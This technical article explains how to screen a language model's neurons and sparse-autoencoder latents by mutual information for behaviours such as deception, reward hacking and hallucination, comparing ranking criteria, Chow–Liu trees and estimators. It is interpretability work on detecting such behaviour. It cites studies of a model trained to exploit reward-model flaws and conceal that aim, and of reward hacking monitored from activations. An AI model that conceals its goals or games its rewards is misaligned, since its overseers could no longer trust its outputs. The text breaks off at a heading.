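# Screening a model's neurons and learned features by mutual information: what Chow–Liu trees assume and where superposition breaks them

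## Screening a model's internal units for a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. In doing so it computes many intermediate quantities, all of which a researcher with access to the model can record. Screening narrows these to a short list for closer study, chosen because they vary with a behaviour of interest, such as deceiving a user. Two screening methods come from information theory. Mutual-information ranking scores each internal variable by how much it reduces uncertainty about whether the behaviour occurred. A Chow–Liu tree, which C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu introduced in 1968, connects all the variables in a loop-free graph along their strongest pairwise dependences, so a researcher can see which ones lie close to the behaviour.

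### Activations, neurons and latents

The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) points out that recording them is trivial. However, nobody can yet read them the way one reads a sentence.

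Most layers of a transformer contain an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measure neurons inside the feed-forward block in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, just after a nonlinear function has acted on each coordinate separately. This makes a single coordinate there more likely to be meaningful on its own than one in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model, has 34 layers with 10,240 feed-forward neurons in each. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) screened all 348,160 in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*.

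A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability work, start from the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Screening would be fairly easy if every feature had its own neuron. In superposition, however, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. This causes interference, meaning that activity in one feature shifts the readout of any other feature whose direction overlaps with it. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If three features have directions spaced evenly around a plane, moving one unit along any of them changes the readout of each of the other two by minus one half, even though those features haven't changed.

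A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes

h = φ(Wx + b), x̂ = Vh + c,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x, the columns of V are the dictionary directions, and φ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries of h to zero. Each entry of h is a latent. The autoencoder that Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 latents and keeps 256 of them active at a time, about 0.4%. The hope is that each latent picks out one feature, and it comes true only in part.

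"Unit" here means a neuron or a latent, since either can be screened. Latents have had most of the attention in recent years, but neurons remain a serious option. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's subject–verb agreement.

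### From tokens to transcripts

A unit has one activation per token, while a behaviour such as deception belongs to a whole response, so screening requires pooling the token values a₁, …, a_N into one number. The usual choices are the last value a_N, the mean (1/N) Σ a_t, the maximum, or a count of tokens on which the unit passes a threshold. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses the count, setting each latent's threshold at the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another option, in which a classifier learns how much weight to give each token.

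The choice of how to pool activations across tokens can matter more than the statistic computed from them. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares pooling rules across 20 domains for a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. It reports AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Using the last token gave 0.952, the mean over response tokens 0.932, the maximum 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853. Including prompt tokens in the mean seems to dilute the signal. In the LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a difference between deceptive and honest responses disappeared entirely when the author pooled over the full conversation.

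The last token is not always the best choice, though. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling recovers information no single position retains. Taking the maximum discards repeated weaker activations, and in the document-search experiments of *Latent Terms* (2026), it did slightly but consistently worse than a sum. All pooling also hides some differences between units. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of averages over French text, which cannot separate a unit for French nouns from one for French verbs.

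When the units are latents, the order of averaging and encoding also changes the result. The LessWrong post averages the activation vectors first and runs the autoencoder on the average. Because φ is nonlinear, this differs from averaging the latents, and a latent that activates strongly on a single token can be missing from the result.

### The behaviour label

A behaviour label records, yes or no, whether the behaviour of interest occurred in a transcript. A screen can be no better than its labels, and researchers produce them in different ways.

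For deception, the LessWrong post uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward model and to hide that aim. A public dataset supplies 3,573 pairs of responses, one concealing the aim and one admitting it. The post records the model's activations on these ready-made texts, so the label describes whether the text conceals the aim. This does not test whether the same latents would fire while the model composed a deception of its own.

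Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits weaknesses in its training objective instead of doing what its designers wanted. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models on examples of it and trained a classifier to tell the activations of the hacking version from those of an ordinary version. They averaged the classifier's token-by-token probabilities into one score per response and compared the resulting decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. The training label marks which version wrote the text, so a decent answer from the hacking version is still labelled a hack.

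Hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers, can be checked against an answer key, which seems to make them the easiest of the three behaviours to label. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, sampled several answers to each trivia question, labelled them by factual correctness and measured neuron activity at the answer tokens. Cavus and colleagues used a stricter rule. They drew ten answers per question, labelled a case faithful if all ten matched the key and hallucinated if none did, and discarded the rest. But their judge marks an explicit refusal as incorrect, so a question that the model declines ten times is labelled hallucinated, and a neuron associated with refusal could be mistaken for one associated with hallucination.

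### Dependence, added information and cause

A researcher may screen for units that depend on the behaviour, meaning that their activations are distributed differently when it occurs. The researcher may instead want a set without duplicates, in which each unit adds information that the others lack, or the units that cause the behaviour, so that changing them would change what the model does. These aims are easy to confuse because a unit that meets one often seems to meet all three.

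*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) detected medical hallucination from the neurons of four models with AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, so neuron activity and hallucination were clearly dependent. Neurons picked for their individual scores beat random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and at around 300 neurons random sets did as well. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports the same pattern for factual questions. Most high-scoring neurons therefore carry information that many others also carry. Although the top neurons predicted hallucination, intervening on them gave Vankadaru and colleagues no reliable control over it.

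Munigety found a milder gap in GPT-2 small, an old, much-studied model, on a task where it must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Some latents responded very selectively to particular names. They had some causal effect but were not necessary for the task, since the model was still right on 98% of prompts after Munigety ablated fifteen of them at once, removing their contribution.

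Mutual information measures the dependence between a unit's activation and the behaviour, and conditional mutual information measures what the unit adds once other units are known. Neither can establish from recorded activations alone that a unit causes the behaviour, so both Vankadaru and colleagues and Munigety then ran interventions.

### Measuring information in bits

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 transcripts, 20 of which show deception, and an autoencoder with 65,536 latents. Let Y be the label, 1 for deception and 0 otherwise. Its entropy, the average uncertainty about it before looking at any latent, is

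H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

When p(1) = 0.01, the label's entropy is 0.01 × 6.644 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. The entropy is low because an auditor who always guesses "no" is right 99% of the time.

The mutual information between a unit X and the label is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the entropy of the label that remains, on average, once X is known. The remainder cannot fall below zero, so I(X; Y) can never exceed H(Y). No latent can share more than 0.081 bits with this label, and neither can all 65,536 together.

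Take a latent that fires on 80 of the transcripts, as follows.

| | Deception | No deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Latent silent | 4 | 1,916 | 1,920 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

When the latent fires, 20% of transcripts are deceptive and the label's entropy is 0.722 bits. When it doesn't fire, 0.2% are deceptive and the entropy is 0.0216 bits. Weighting each case by its frequency gives H(Y | X) = 0.04 × 0.722 + 0.96 × 0.0216 = 0.0496 bits. Subtracting this from the label's overall entropy of 0.0808 bits gives a mutual information of 0.031 bits. That is a small number for a latent that fires on 16 of the 20 deceptive transcripts, but it is 39% of the maximum possible, which is the label's overall entropy.

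Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The divergence is zero only when p and q agree everywhere, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence of the true joint distribution of X and Y from the one they would have if independent. Under independence, the top-left cell of the table would hold 0.8 transcripts, but it holds 16, twenty times as many. That cell contributes 0.008 × log₂ 20 = 0.0346 bits and the other three together subtract 0.0034, so the total is again 0.031 bits.

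Conditional mutual information is what X adds about Y once a third variable Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

A second latent that fires on exactly the same 80 transcripts would also have 0.031 bits of mutual information with the label, so a ranking would put the two side by side. But given either one, the other adds no information about the label. Two units can also be informative together even though each looks useless alone.

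These scores depend heavily on how common the behaviour is in the data. Morise assumes that an example is equally likely to come from either of two datasets, A and B, and for a latent that fires with probability p_A in one and p_B in the other, the mutual information with the dataset label becomes

I = H(m) − ½H(p_A) − ½H(p_B), with m = (p_A + p_B)/2,

where H(p) is now the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. The latent in the table fires on 80% of deceptive transcripts and 3.2% of the rest. In a balanced dataset those same rates would earn it 0.52 bits out of a possible 1. A score from a balanced benchmark therefore tells an auditor little about the score to expect when the behaviour is rare, and dividing by the ceiling does not repair this, since 52% is still not 39%.

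The ceiling applies only to pairs that include the label. Two latents that each fire on half the transcripts can have up to one bit of mutual information with each other, twelve times the maximum either could have with the label. This doesn't affect a ranking of latents by their mutual information with the label, but building a Chow–Liu tree requires comparing all pairs, including pairs of latents.

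### What stands in for a direct test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to build a Chow–Liu tree over a language model's units and a safety label. The most similar-sounding work is *StructLens* (2026), which builds maximum spanning trees from a language model's internal representations, but its trees connect tokens rather than units. Chow–Liu trees are still used elsewhere in machine learning, usually over the variables of a dataset. For example, *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) starts its models from such a tree. The theory is also well established. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010) reviews the central result, that the Chow–Liu tree gives the tree-structured distribution closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

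The best evidence for trees over large numbers of neurons comes from biology. *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations* (2023) computes the optimal mutual-information tree for 1,485 cells in a mouse hippocampus. In the follow-up, *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024), the best tree captured 50 times as much information as a random one while using about 0.1% of the pairwise correlations. These results are encouraging about scale, but they involve no behaviour label and come from mouse neurons rather than autoencoder latents.

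Some dependence graphs for language models are not restricted to trees. The LessWrong post *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* links latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 in Gemma 2 27B, using regressions that predict each latent from its neighbours. Its author knew of no earlier attempt to model conditional dependence between latents. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* takes a similar approach and finds sparse graphs that are stable under resampling. Neither includes a behaviour as a variable in its graph.

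Finally, examples of scoring units by their mutual information with a label have been easier to find than examples of building a graph of them. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) scored every neuron against medical diagnoses and used shuffled labels to rule out chance, but its model was for tables of patient data. Morise's work is closer because it uses language-model latents and compares harmful and harmless responses. However, he uses the scores differently, summing them over all the latents and designing a steering vector, which is added to the activations to push the model towards harmless answers.

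## Ranking units one at a time

The simplest way to screen units is to score each one separately. A researcher records the pooled activation Xᵢ of unit i on every transcript, estimates its mutual information with the behaviour label,

J(Xᵢ) = I(Xᵢ; Y),

sorts the units by this score and keeps the top k. The researcher can fix k in advance or keep every unit that passes a threshold. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, list seventeen ways of selecting variables by information, and this one, from 1992, is the oldest. It is also cheap. An autoencoder with 65,536 latents needs 65,536 scores, whereas scoring every pair of latents would take about 2.1 billion.

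Mutual information is zero only when the unit and the label are independent, so in principle it can detect any kind of dependence. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 in every honest transcript and either 0 or 2, equally often, in deceptive ones. Its average is 1 in both groups, so comparing averages would miss it. But its activation determines the label, so its mutual information with the label equals the label's entropy. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten also leaves its mutual information unchanged, whereas a difference in averages would grow tenfold.

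A common justification for the method is that mutual information puts upper and lower bounds on the error rate of the best possible classifier. For a yes-or-no label, the error rate is at most half of H(Y | X). For the latent from the earlier example, which fires on 16 of 20 deceptive transcripts and 64 of 1,980 honest ones, H(Y | X) is 0.0496 bits, so the best classifier using it errs on at most 2.5% of transcripts. Its actual error rate is 1%, the same as always guessing "no", because most transcripts are honest even when the latent fires. When the behaviour is rare, a unit can therefore rank high without changing any yes-or-no decision, though it may still help an auditor choose which transcripts to read.

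### Comparison with simpler scores

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared mutual information with other scores for choosing neurons. They used seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether a text is in French, whether a token is a verb and whether a name belongs to a politician. For each feature and layer, they used one of the scores to choose k neurons, trained a logistic regression, called a sparse probe, on those neurons alone and tested it on held-out text.

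They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the probe finds). They averaged these scores over models and features, taking the best layer each time.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
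| Difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a penalised logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set of k | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mutual information did no better than the difference in averages and took about 110 times as long. The last two methods consider neurons jointly. The penalised regression starts with many neurons and pushes most of their weights towards zero. It was the worst of the four non-random methods at choosing one neuron and the best at choosing eight. We would expect this if the eight neurons with the highest individual scores carry some of the same information, though the gap is only two points.

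The comparison is less fair to mutual information than it looks, because Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in averages to save computation. That is half of a layer in the smallest Pythia model and 6% of one in the largest. This step would have removed the neuron described above, which has equal averages and a perfect mutual information score, before anyone computed its mutual information. The experiment therefore shows that mutual information is a poor way to reorder a list already selected by difference in averages, but it doesn't show how many neurons mutual information would have found on its own.

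Of the features they tested, falsehood was the closest to a safety-relevant behaviour. They had expected to find a neuron dedicated to false statements, but small probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Even then, they suspected that the probe was detecting something like confusion at an unexpected completion. If deception is spread across as many neurons in a current model, a shortlist of 50 units will miss much of the signal. The hallucination results of Vankadaru and colleagues also suggest a widely spread signal, since about 300 random neurons did as well as 300 chosen ones.

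A unit's score also depends on which negative examples are in the dataset. One Pythia neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the negatives were mostly random tokens. But in running text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which are too rare to show up in a random sample. Similarly, a screen for deception will rank a negotiation latent high if most of the deceptive transcripts are negotiations and few of the honest ones are.

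### Saliency and selectivity

One way to catch such units is to score them against many labels. ConceptTracer, the tool that Knauer and colleagues built for this, calculates two numbers for unit i and label c:

saliency(i, c) = I(Xᵢ; Y_c), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1,

selectivity(i, c) = saliency(i, c) / Σ saliency(i, c′), summing over all labels c′.

Saliency is the usual ranking score. Selectivity is the share of a unit's total saliency that belongs to one label. It doesn't account for responses to anything unlabelled, so the negotiation latent would have lower selectivity if negotiation were among the labels. Selectivity also depends on the number of labels, since a unit equally salient for all of them has a selectivity of 0.04 with 24 labels and 0.003 with 354.

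In TabPFN, the model for tabular data that Knauer and colleagues studied, under 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a specific diagnosis. Sparse probes found some of the best pairs of neuron and diagnosis but missed the most selective ones, which Knauer and colleagues conclude can only be found by exhaustive search. Sparse probes can miss selective neurons because they pick neurons that predict well together, and a neuron that responds to several diagnoses may predict one of them better than a more selective neuron does.

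*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), an earlier paper on the same model, looked for neurons that respond to only one concept and found none. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the best pair was statistically significant on two of four prediction tasks. The paper scored each neuron's saliency by rank, as −ln of the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information. The top neuron for every label therefore gets the maximum score, here ln 2,304 = 7.74, however little information it carries. On one task the selected pair had exactly this score and a p-value of 1.00. ConceptTracer returned to using mutual information itself.

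### Comparing units from different layers

A single ranking of the whole network can also mislead. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small image classifiers and scored each neuron by the mutual information between the image's class and whether the neuron fired. They set neurons to zero one after another, starting with the lowest scores, and measured the error rate. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, removing the lowest-scoring neurons raised the error rate more than removing neurons at random.

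Within a single layer, the ranking worked as hoped, at least in networks whose neurons output zero for any negative input. Ranking across layers is less reliable because scores tend to rise with depth. Early neurons respond to general features that indicate the class only in combination, so they fill the bottom of the list even though every later layer depends on them. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing scores across layers. These networks had between 200 and 1,500 hidden neurons and did not process language, but researchers can easily follow the advice in a language model by ranking each layer separately and comparing the lists afterwards.

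They removed neurons cumulatively because removing only one barely changes a network with many redundant neurons. This redundancy also complicates the ranking.

### Redundant units

Latent A, the one that fires on 80 of the 2,000 transcripts, misses four deceptive ones. Suppose another latent, B, fires on only those four. Every transcript B fires on is deceptive, but it fires so rarely that its mutual information with the label is 0.014 bits, compared with 0.031 for A. If the dictionary contains nine copies of A, then A and its copies take the top ten places, and a researcher who keeps ten latents discards B.

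Together, the ten latents provide 0.031 bits, no more than A alone. A and B together provide 0.052 bits, so B adds 0.021 bits to A. This is more than B's individual score because A already accounts for most of the deceptive transcripts that B misses.

Exact copies are unusual, but near-copies have a similar effect. Whether this matters depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to find all the copies, because the behaviour may persist if one remains. For that purpose, a sparse probe has the opposite defect because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, searching for the smallest sufficient set can miss important neurons that are redundant in the probe's data. They suggest repeatedly removing the neurons already found and searching again.

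### Units that are informative only together

Redundancy makes the list longer than necessary, and synergy can leave the most informative units off it. Suppose that unit P fires when the model represents a claim as true, and unit Q fires when its response asserts the claim. In this example, a transcript counts as deceptive if only one of them fires, meaning that the model denies what it represents as true or asserts what it represents as false.

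| | Q fires (claim asserted) | Q silent (claim denied) |
|---|---|---|
| P fires (represented as true) | 990 honest | 10 deceptive |
| P silent (represented as false) | 10 deceptive | 990 honest |

P fires on 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them deceptive, and is silent on 1,000, of which 10 are also deceptive. Knowing whether P fires therefore doesn't help predict the label, and the same is true of Q. Each has zero mutual information with the label and would rank the same as units unrelated to deception. Together, they determine the label and provide all 0.081 bits of its entropy. This pattern, in which the label is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, is called exclusive or.

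The example relies on an exact balance. If the model lied more often by asserting falsehoods than by denying truths, P and Q would each get a small positive score. A later layer might also contain a unit that computes the mismatch, and that unit would rank high.

Most combinations are less extreme. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female footballers, which a model might represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer". If each property applied independently to half the people in a dataset, each neuron would have 0.138 bits of mutual information with the feature, about a quarter of the 0.544 bits that all three provide together. The neurons would probably still make the shortlist, but their individual scores wouldn't show how well they work as a set.

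They also found a real case in which neurons had to be read together. In an early layer of a Pythia model, three neurons each fired on the phrase "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, some of which activated them more strongly than "social security" did. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

### Scores that take other units into account

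Two well-known alternatives choose units one after another and score each candidate against the set S already chosen. Minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2005, subtracts the candidate's average mutual information with the chosen units:

J_mRMR(Xᵢ) = I(Xᵢ; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ), summing over the units j in S.

Joint mutual information, or JMI, which Yang and Moody proposed in 1999, pairs the candidate with each chosen unit and adds up what the pairs reveal about the label:

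J_JMI(Xᵢ) = Σ I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; Y).

Each term in this sum equals I(Xⱼ; Y) + I(Xᵢ; Y | Xⱼ). The first part is the same for every candidate, so JMI ranks candidates by their average conditional mutual information with the label, given one chosen unit at a time. Brown and colleagues write this as

I(Xᵢ; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ [I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ) − I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Y)],

which is mRMR with one more term, the dependence between the two units among transcripts with the same label.

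The table shows both criteria for the examples above when S contains a single unit. The JMI column gives the conditional form, which produces the same ranking.

| Already chosen | Candidate | Individual score | mRMR | JMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A copy of A | 0.031 | −0.211 | 0 |
| A | B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| A | An unrelated latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | Q | 0 | −0.919 | 0.081 |

Both criteria correctly rank B above a copy of A, but they disagree about Q. Because P and Q agree on 99% of transcripts, mRMR treats Q as a near-copy of P and ranks it below an unrelated latent. JMI gives Q the highest possible score, but only once P is in the set. P starts with a score of zero, so there is no reason to add it.

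mRMR works even less well when the behaviour is rare. The label's entropy caps the first term at 0.081 bits but does not cap the penalty. Any candidate that shares more than 0.081 bits with the first chosen unit therefore gets a negative score, however informative it is, and ranks below latents unrelated to deception. JMI avoids this because conditional mutual information with the label can never exceed the label's entropy. Balancing the dataset reduces the problem by raising the cap to one bit.

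### What each criterion assumes

Brown and colleagues explain these criteria by starting from a goal and working out which shortcuts lead to each formula. The goal is to maximise the conditional likelihood, the probability that a classifier q gives to the true labels when it sees only the chosen units. With enough data, the average negative log-likelihood becomes a sum of three terms:

E[log p(y | x_S) / q(y | x_S)] + I(X_rest; Y | X_S) + H(Y | X).

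The first term measures how far the classifier falls short of the best one for the chosen units. The last term is the uncertainty about the label that would remain given every unit, so the choice of units doesn't affect it. A researcher who selects units before training the classifier should therefore minimise the middle term, which is the information about the label that the discarded units would add to the chosen ones.

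Adding the unit with the largest I(Xᵢ; Y | X_S) reduces this term as much as any single addition can. Brown and colleagues prove that it also increases the conditional likelihood as much as possible at that step, although choosing the best unit at each step may not produce the best set. I(Xᵢ; Y | X_S) is hard to estimate because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no units have 1,024, and 20 deceptive transcripts are too few to cover them.

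The shortcuts begin by expanding the exact score:

I(Xᵢ; Y | X_S) = I(Xᵢ; Y) − I(Xᵢ; X_S) + I(Xᵢ; X_S | Y).

The last term has a plus sign, so a candidate correlated with the chosen units isn't necessarily redundant. The correlation helps if it is stronger within each class than overall. P and Q are the extreme case, since they always agree in honest transcripts and always disagree in deceptive ones.

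Now assume that the chosen units are independent of one another once the candidate is known, both overall and within each class. The two terms involving the whole set then split into sums over pairs, apart from constants that don't affect the choice:

I(Xᵢ; Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ) + Σ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Y).

If every pair of units is also independent within each class, the last sum is zero. If every pair is independent overall as well, the middle sum is also zero, and only the individual score remains. Ranking units one at a time is therefore the right procedure when all these independence assumptions hold.

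mRMR leaves out the last sum, so it assumes independence within each class. It also divides the middle sum by the number of chosen units, which Brown and colleagues interpret as a growing belief that units are independent overall. JMI keeps both sums and divides both, so it moves gradually towards both assumptions. Peng and colleagues had claimed that mRMR was equivalent to the exact score, and this analysis shows that it is not.

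In practice, dividing the sums matters more than the extra term. Brown and colleagues tested nine criteria on 15 datasets, choosing ten variables each time and classifying each case by its three nearest neighbours. JMI had the best average rank for accuracy at 2.6, followed by mRMR at 3.6, while individual ranking came sixth at 5.4. A version of mRMR without the division did worse, at 6.5. As its set grew, the undivided penalty outweighed everything else, and the method began picking variables just because they differed from those already chosen. Individual ranking was the most stable when the data changed slightly, because it estimates the simplest distributions.

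These results only slightly favour JMI. At the 99% confidence level, it was significantly better than only the two lowest-ranked criteria. None of the 15 datasets had more than 256 variables. Five further datasets, most of them gene-expression data, had up to 9,712 variables and fewer than 100 samples, which makes them more like a screen of a language model. The differences between criteria were less clear on these five, and on one of them all nine criteria performed about equally well.

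### Dependence among many units

JMI never looks at more than two units and the label together. Muvunza, Kraev and colleagues (2025), in *MINERVA*, developed a method that considers all the variables at once. They start with a generalisation of the exclusive-or problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and equally likely to take any of m values, and let Y be 1 when they are equal. Each variable alone has zero mutual information with Y, but together they have

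I(X₁, X₂; Y) = ((m − 1)/m) log₂(m/(m − 1)) + (1/m) log₂ m,

which is the label's whole entropy. With m = 10, this is 0.47 bits. They argue that such patterns matter in fraud detection, where two transactions from the same device but different users can indicate a stolen account.

MINERVA first trains a neural network to estimate the mutual information between the label and all the variables together. It then multiplies each variable by a weight pᵢ and trains the network and weights to minimise

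−I(p ⊙ X; Y) + c₁ ‖p‖₁/‖p‖₂ + c₂ (‖p‖₂ − a)²,

where p ⊙ X is the list of weighted variables. The c₁ term pushes the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero, and the c₂ term keeps the overall size of the weights close to a. Finally, the method selects the variables whose weights have not fallen to zero.

In a test with 50,000 samples, the label depended on whether two specific variables out of 30 were equal. MINERVA selected exactly those two, as did FOCI, an existing method based on conditional dependence. Five other methods, including one that scores each variable by mutual information, kept all 30.

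A harder test had 40 variables, ten of them relevant. Two of the ten acted as a switch, so that one formula generated the target when they were equal and another when they were not. MINERVA found all ten, while individual mutual information found seven and missed both switch variables. A model trained on the variables selected by individual mutual information explained 70% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for MINERVA's selection and 80% for all 40.

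The advantage disappeared on real data. Muvunza and colleagues also used three million financial transactions, 0.1% of them fraudulent, with 214 variables. No selection method clearly improved on using every variable. The area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare labels, was 0.750 both for the full set and for the 197 variables selected by individual mutual information. MINERVA scored 0.746 with 160 variables and 0.736 with 90.

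An auditor with 65,536 latents and 20 deceptive transcripts faces a much harder search, because the latents form 2.1 billion pairs and many will fit 20 labels well by chance. The auditor would need far more examples to tell a real exclusive-or pair from an accidental one.

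## Estimating mutual information from non-Gaussian activations

The worked examples treated each unit as either on or off and transcript counts as exact probabilities. Real activations can take many values, and a researcher has only a sample of them, so any mutual information score is an estimate. Its error depends on the distribution of the activations and can be larger than the score.

### The shapes of activations

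Many neurons have roughly Gaussian activations before the nonlinearity. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measured these pre-activation values over 100 million tokens in three small models. Most neurons had skewness (asymmetry) near 0 and kurtosis (tail heaviness) near 3, as a Gaussian does. The exceptions were "universal" neurons, which behave much like particular neurons in models trained from other random starting points. Their pre-activation values average well below zero, so they fire less often. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also reports near-zero skewness for GPT-2 on two datasets, but with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian (kurtosis of 3.7 and 3.9).

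The nonlinearity pushes most negative inputs close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so a symmetric distribution becomes skewed, with a long upper tail. A few coordinates also reach extreme values, called massive activations, on a few tokens.

Autoencoder latents are exactly zero on most tokens, 99.6% on average in Morise's autoencoder, but pooling over a whole response makes zeros much less common. If tokens were independent, a latent with the average firing rate would fire at least once in 86% of 500-token responses and 98% of 1,000-token responses. Real latents fire in clusters, so the true figures would be lower, but maximums and counts still tend to rise with length. If deceptive responses are longer than honest ones, many unrelated latents will seem to detect deception.

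Sometimes only the largest activations are informative. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, directions in activation space that stand for concepts such as joy. They scored each token by the dot product of its activation with the vector. On one image dataset, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even in the best layers. But most images containing the concept had at least one token above that threshold.

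Goldberg and colleagues call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators and attribute them to attention. Suppose an attention head reads a concept direction and writes its output along the same direction. They prove that, without noise, the gap between any two tokens' scores grows at each layer by a factor of 1 + λγV, where γ is the strength of the reading, λ is the strength of the writing, and V is an attention-weighted variance of the scores. When the scores have a long upper tail, gaps near the top grow fastest. With enough layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences would fade, but real models seem too shallow for this effect to dominate.

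Taking the maximum over tokens detected concepts better than taking the mean or the last token on all six datasets in the main comparison. On a set of texts labelled with emotions, F1 was 0.45 for the maximum, 0.28 for the mean and 0.21 for the last token. This seems to conflict with *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, in which the maximum did worse than the last token. The labels may explain the difference, since a text contains joy if any part of it does, while compliance is a property of a whole response. Detection usually peaked when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold. Autoencoder latents detected concepts competitively, but changing this fraction made little difference to their performance.

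### Binning

The simplest estimator sorts a unit's activations into bins, counts the transcripts with each combination of bin and label, and puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This introduces two errors, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it.

Merging different activations into one bin can only lose information. Suppose a neuron's 20 highest activations fall on exactly the 20 deceptive transcripts in the running example of 2,000. The neuron identifies the label perfectly, so its mutual information with the label is the full 0.081 bits. With ten bins of 200 transcripts each, the top bin contains all 20 deceptive transcripts and 180 honest ones, and the estimate falls to 0.034 bits. Binning can therefore substantially underestimate mutual information when the signal is in the extreme tail.

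Chance pushes the estimate up. Even if a unit is independent of the label, the deceptive transcripts won't spread perfectly evenly over the bins, and any unevenness makes the score positive. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, give the average excess for an independent unit with r bins and a label with s values:

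bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 2,000 transcripts and a yes-or-no label, this bias is 0.00036 bits for two bins and 0.0032 bits for ten. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts it. The correction doesn't affect the ranking if every unit has the same number of bins, but without it a ranking that mixes on/off latents with ten-bin neurons favours the neurons. Ince and colleagues advise against correcting when the aim is only to test for dependence, because the corrected estimates vary more.

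There is no reliable rule for choosing bin size. With one transcript per bin, the estimate equals the label's entropy, and with a single bin it is zero. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested two distributions with 10,000 points each and found that the best bin size was about 100 points for one and 600 for the other. Latents that are mostly zero can't be divided into equal-sized bins, because identical values must go in the same bin. A natural choice is one bin for zero and one or more for positive values.

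### Nearest-neighbour estimators

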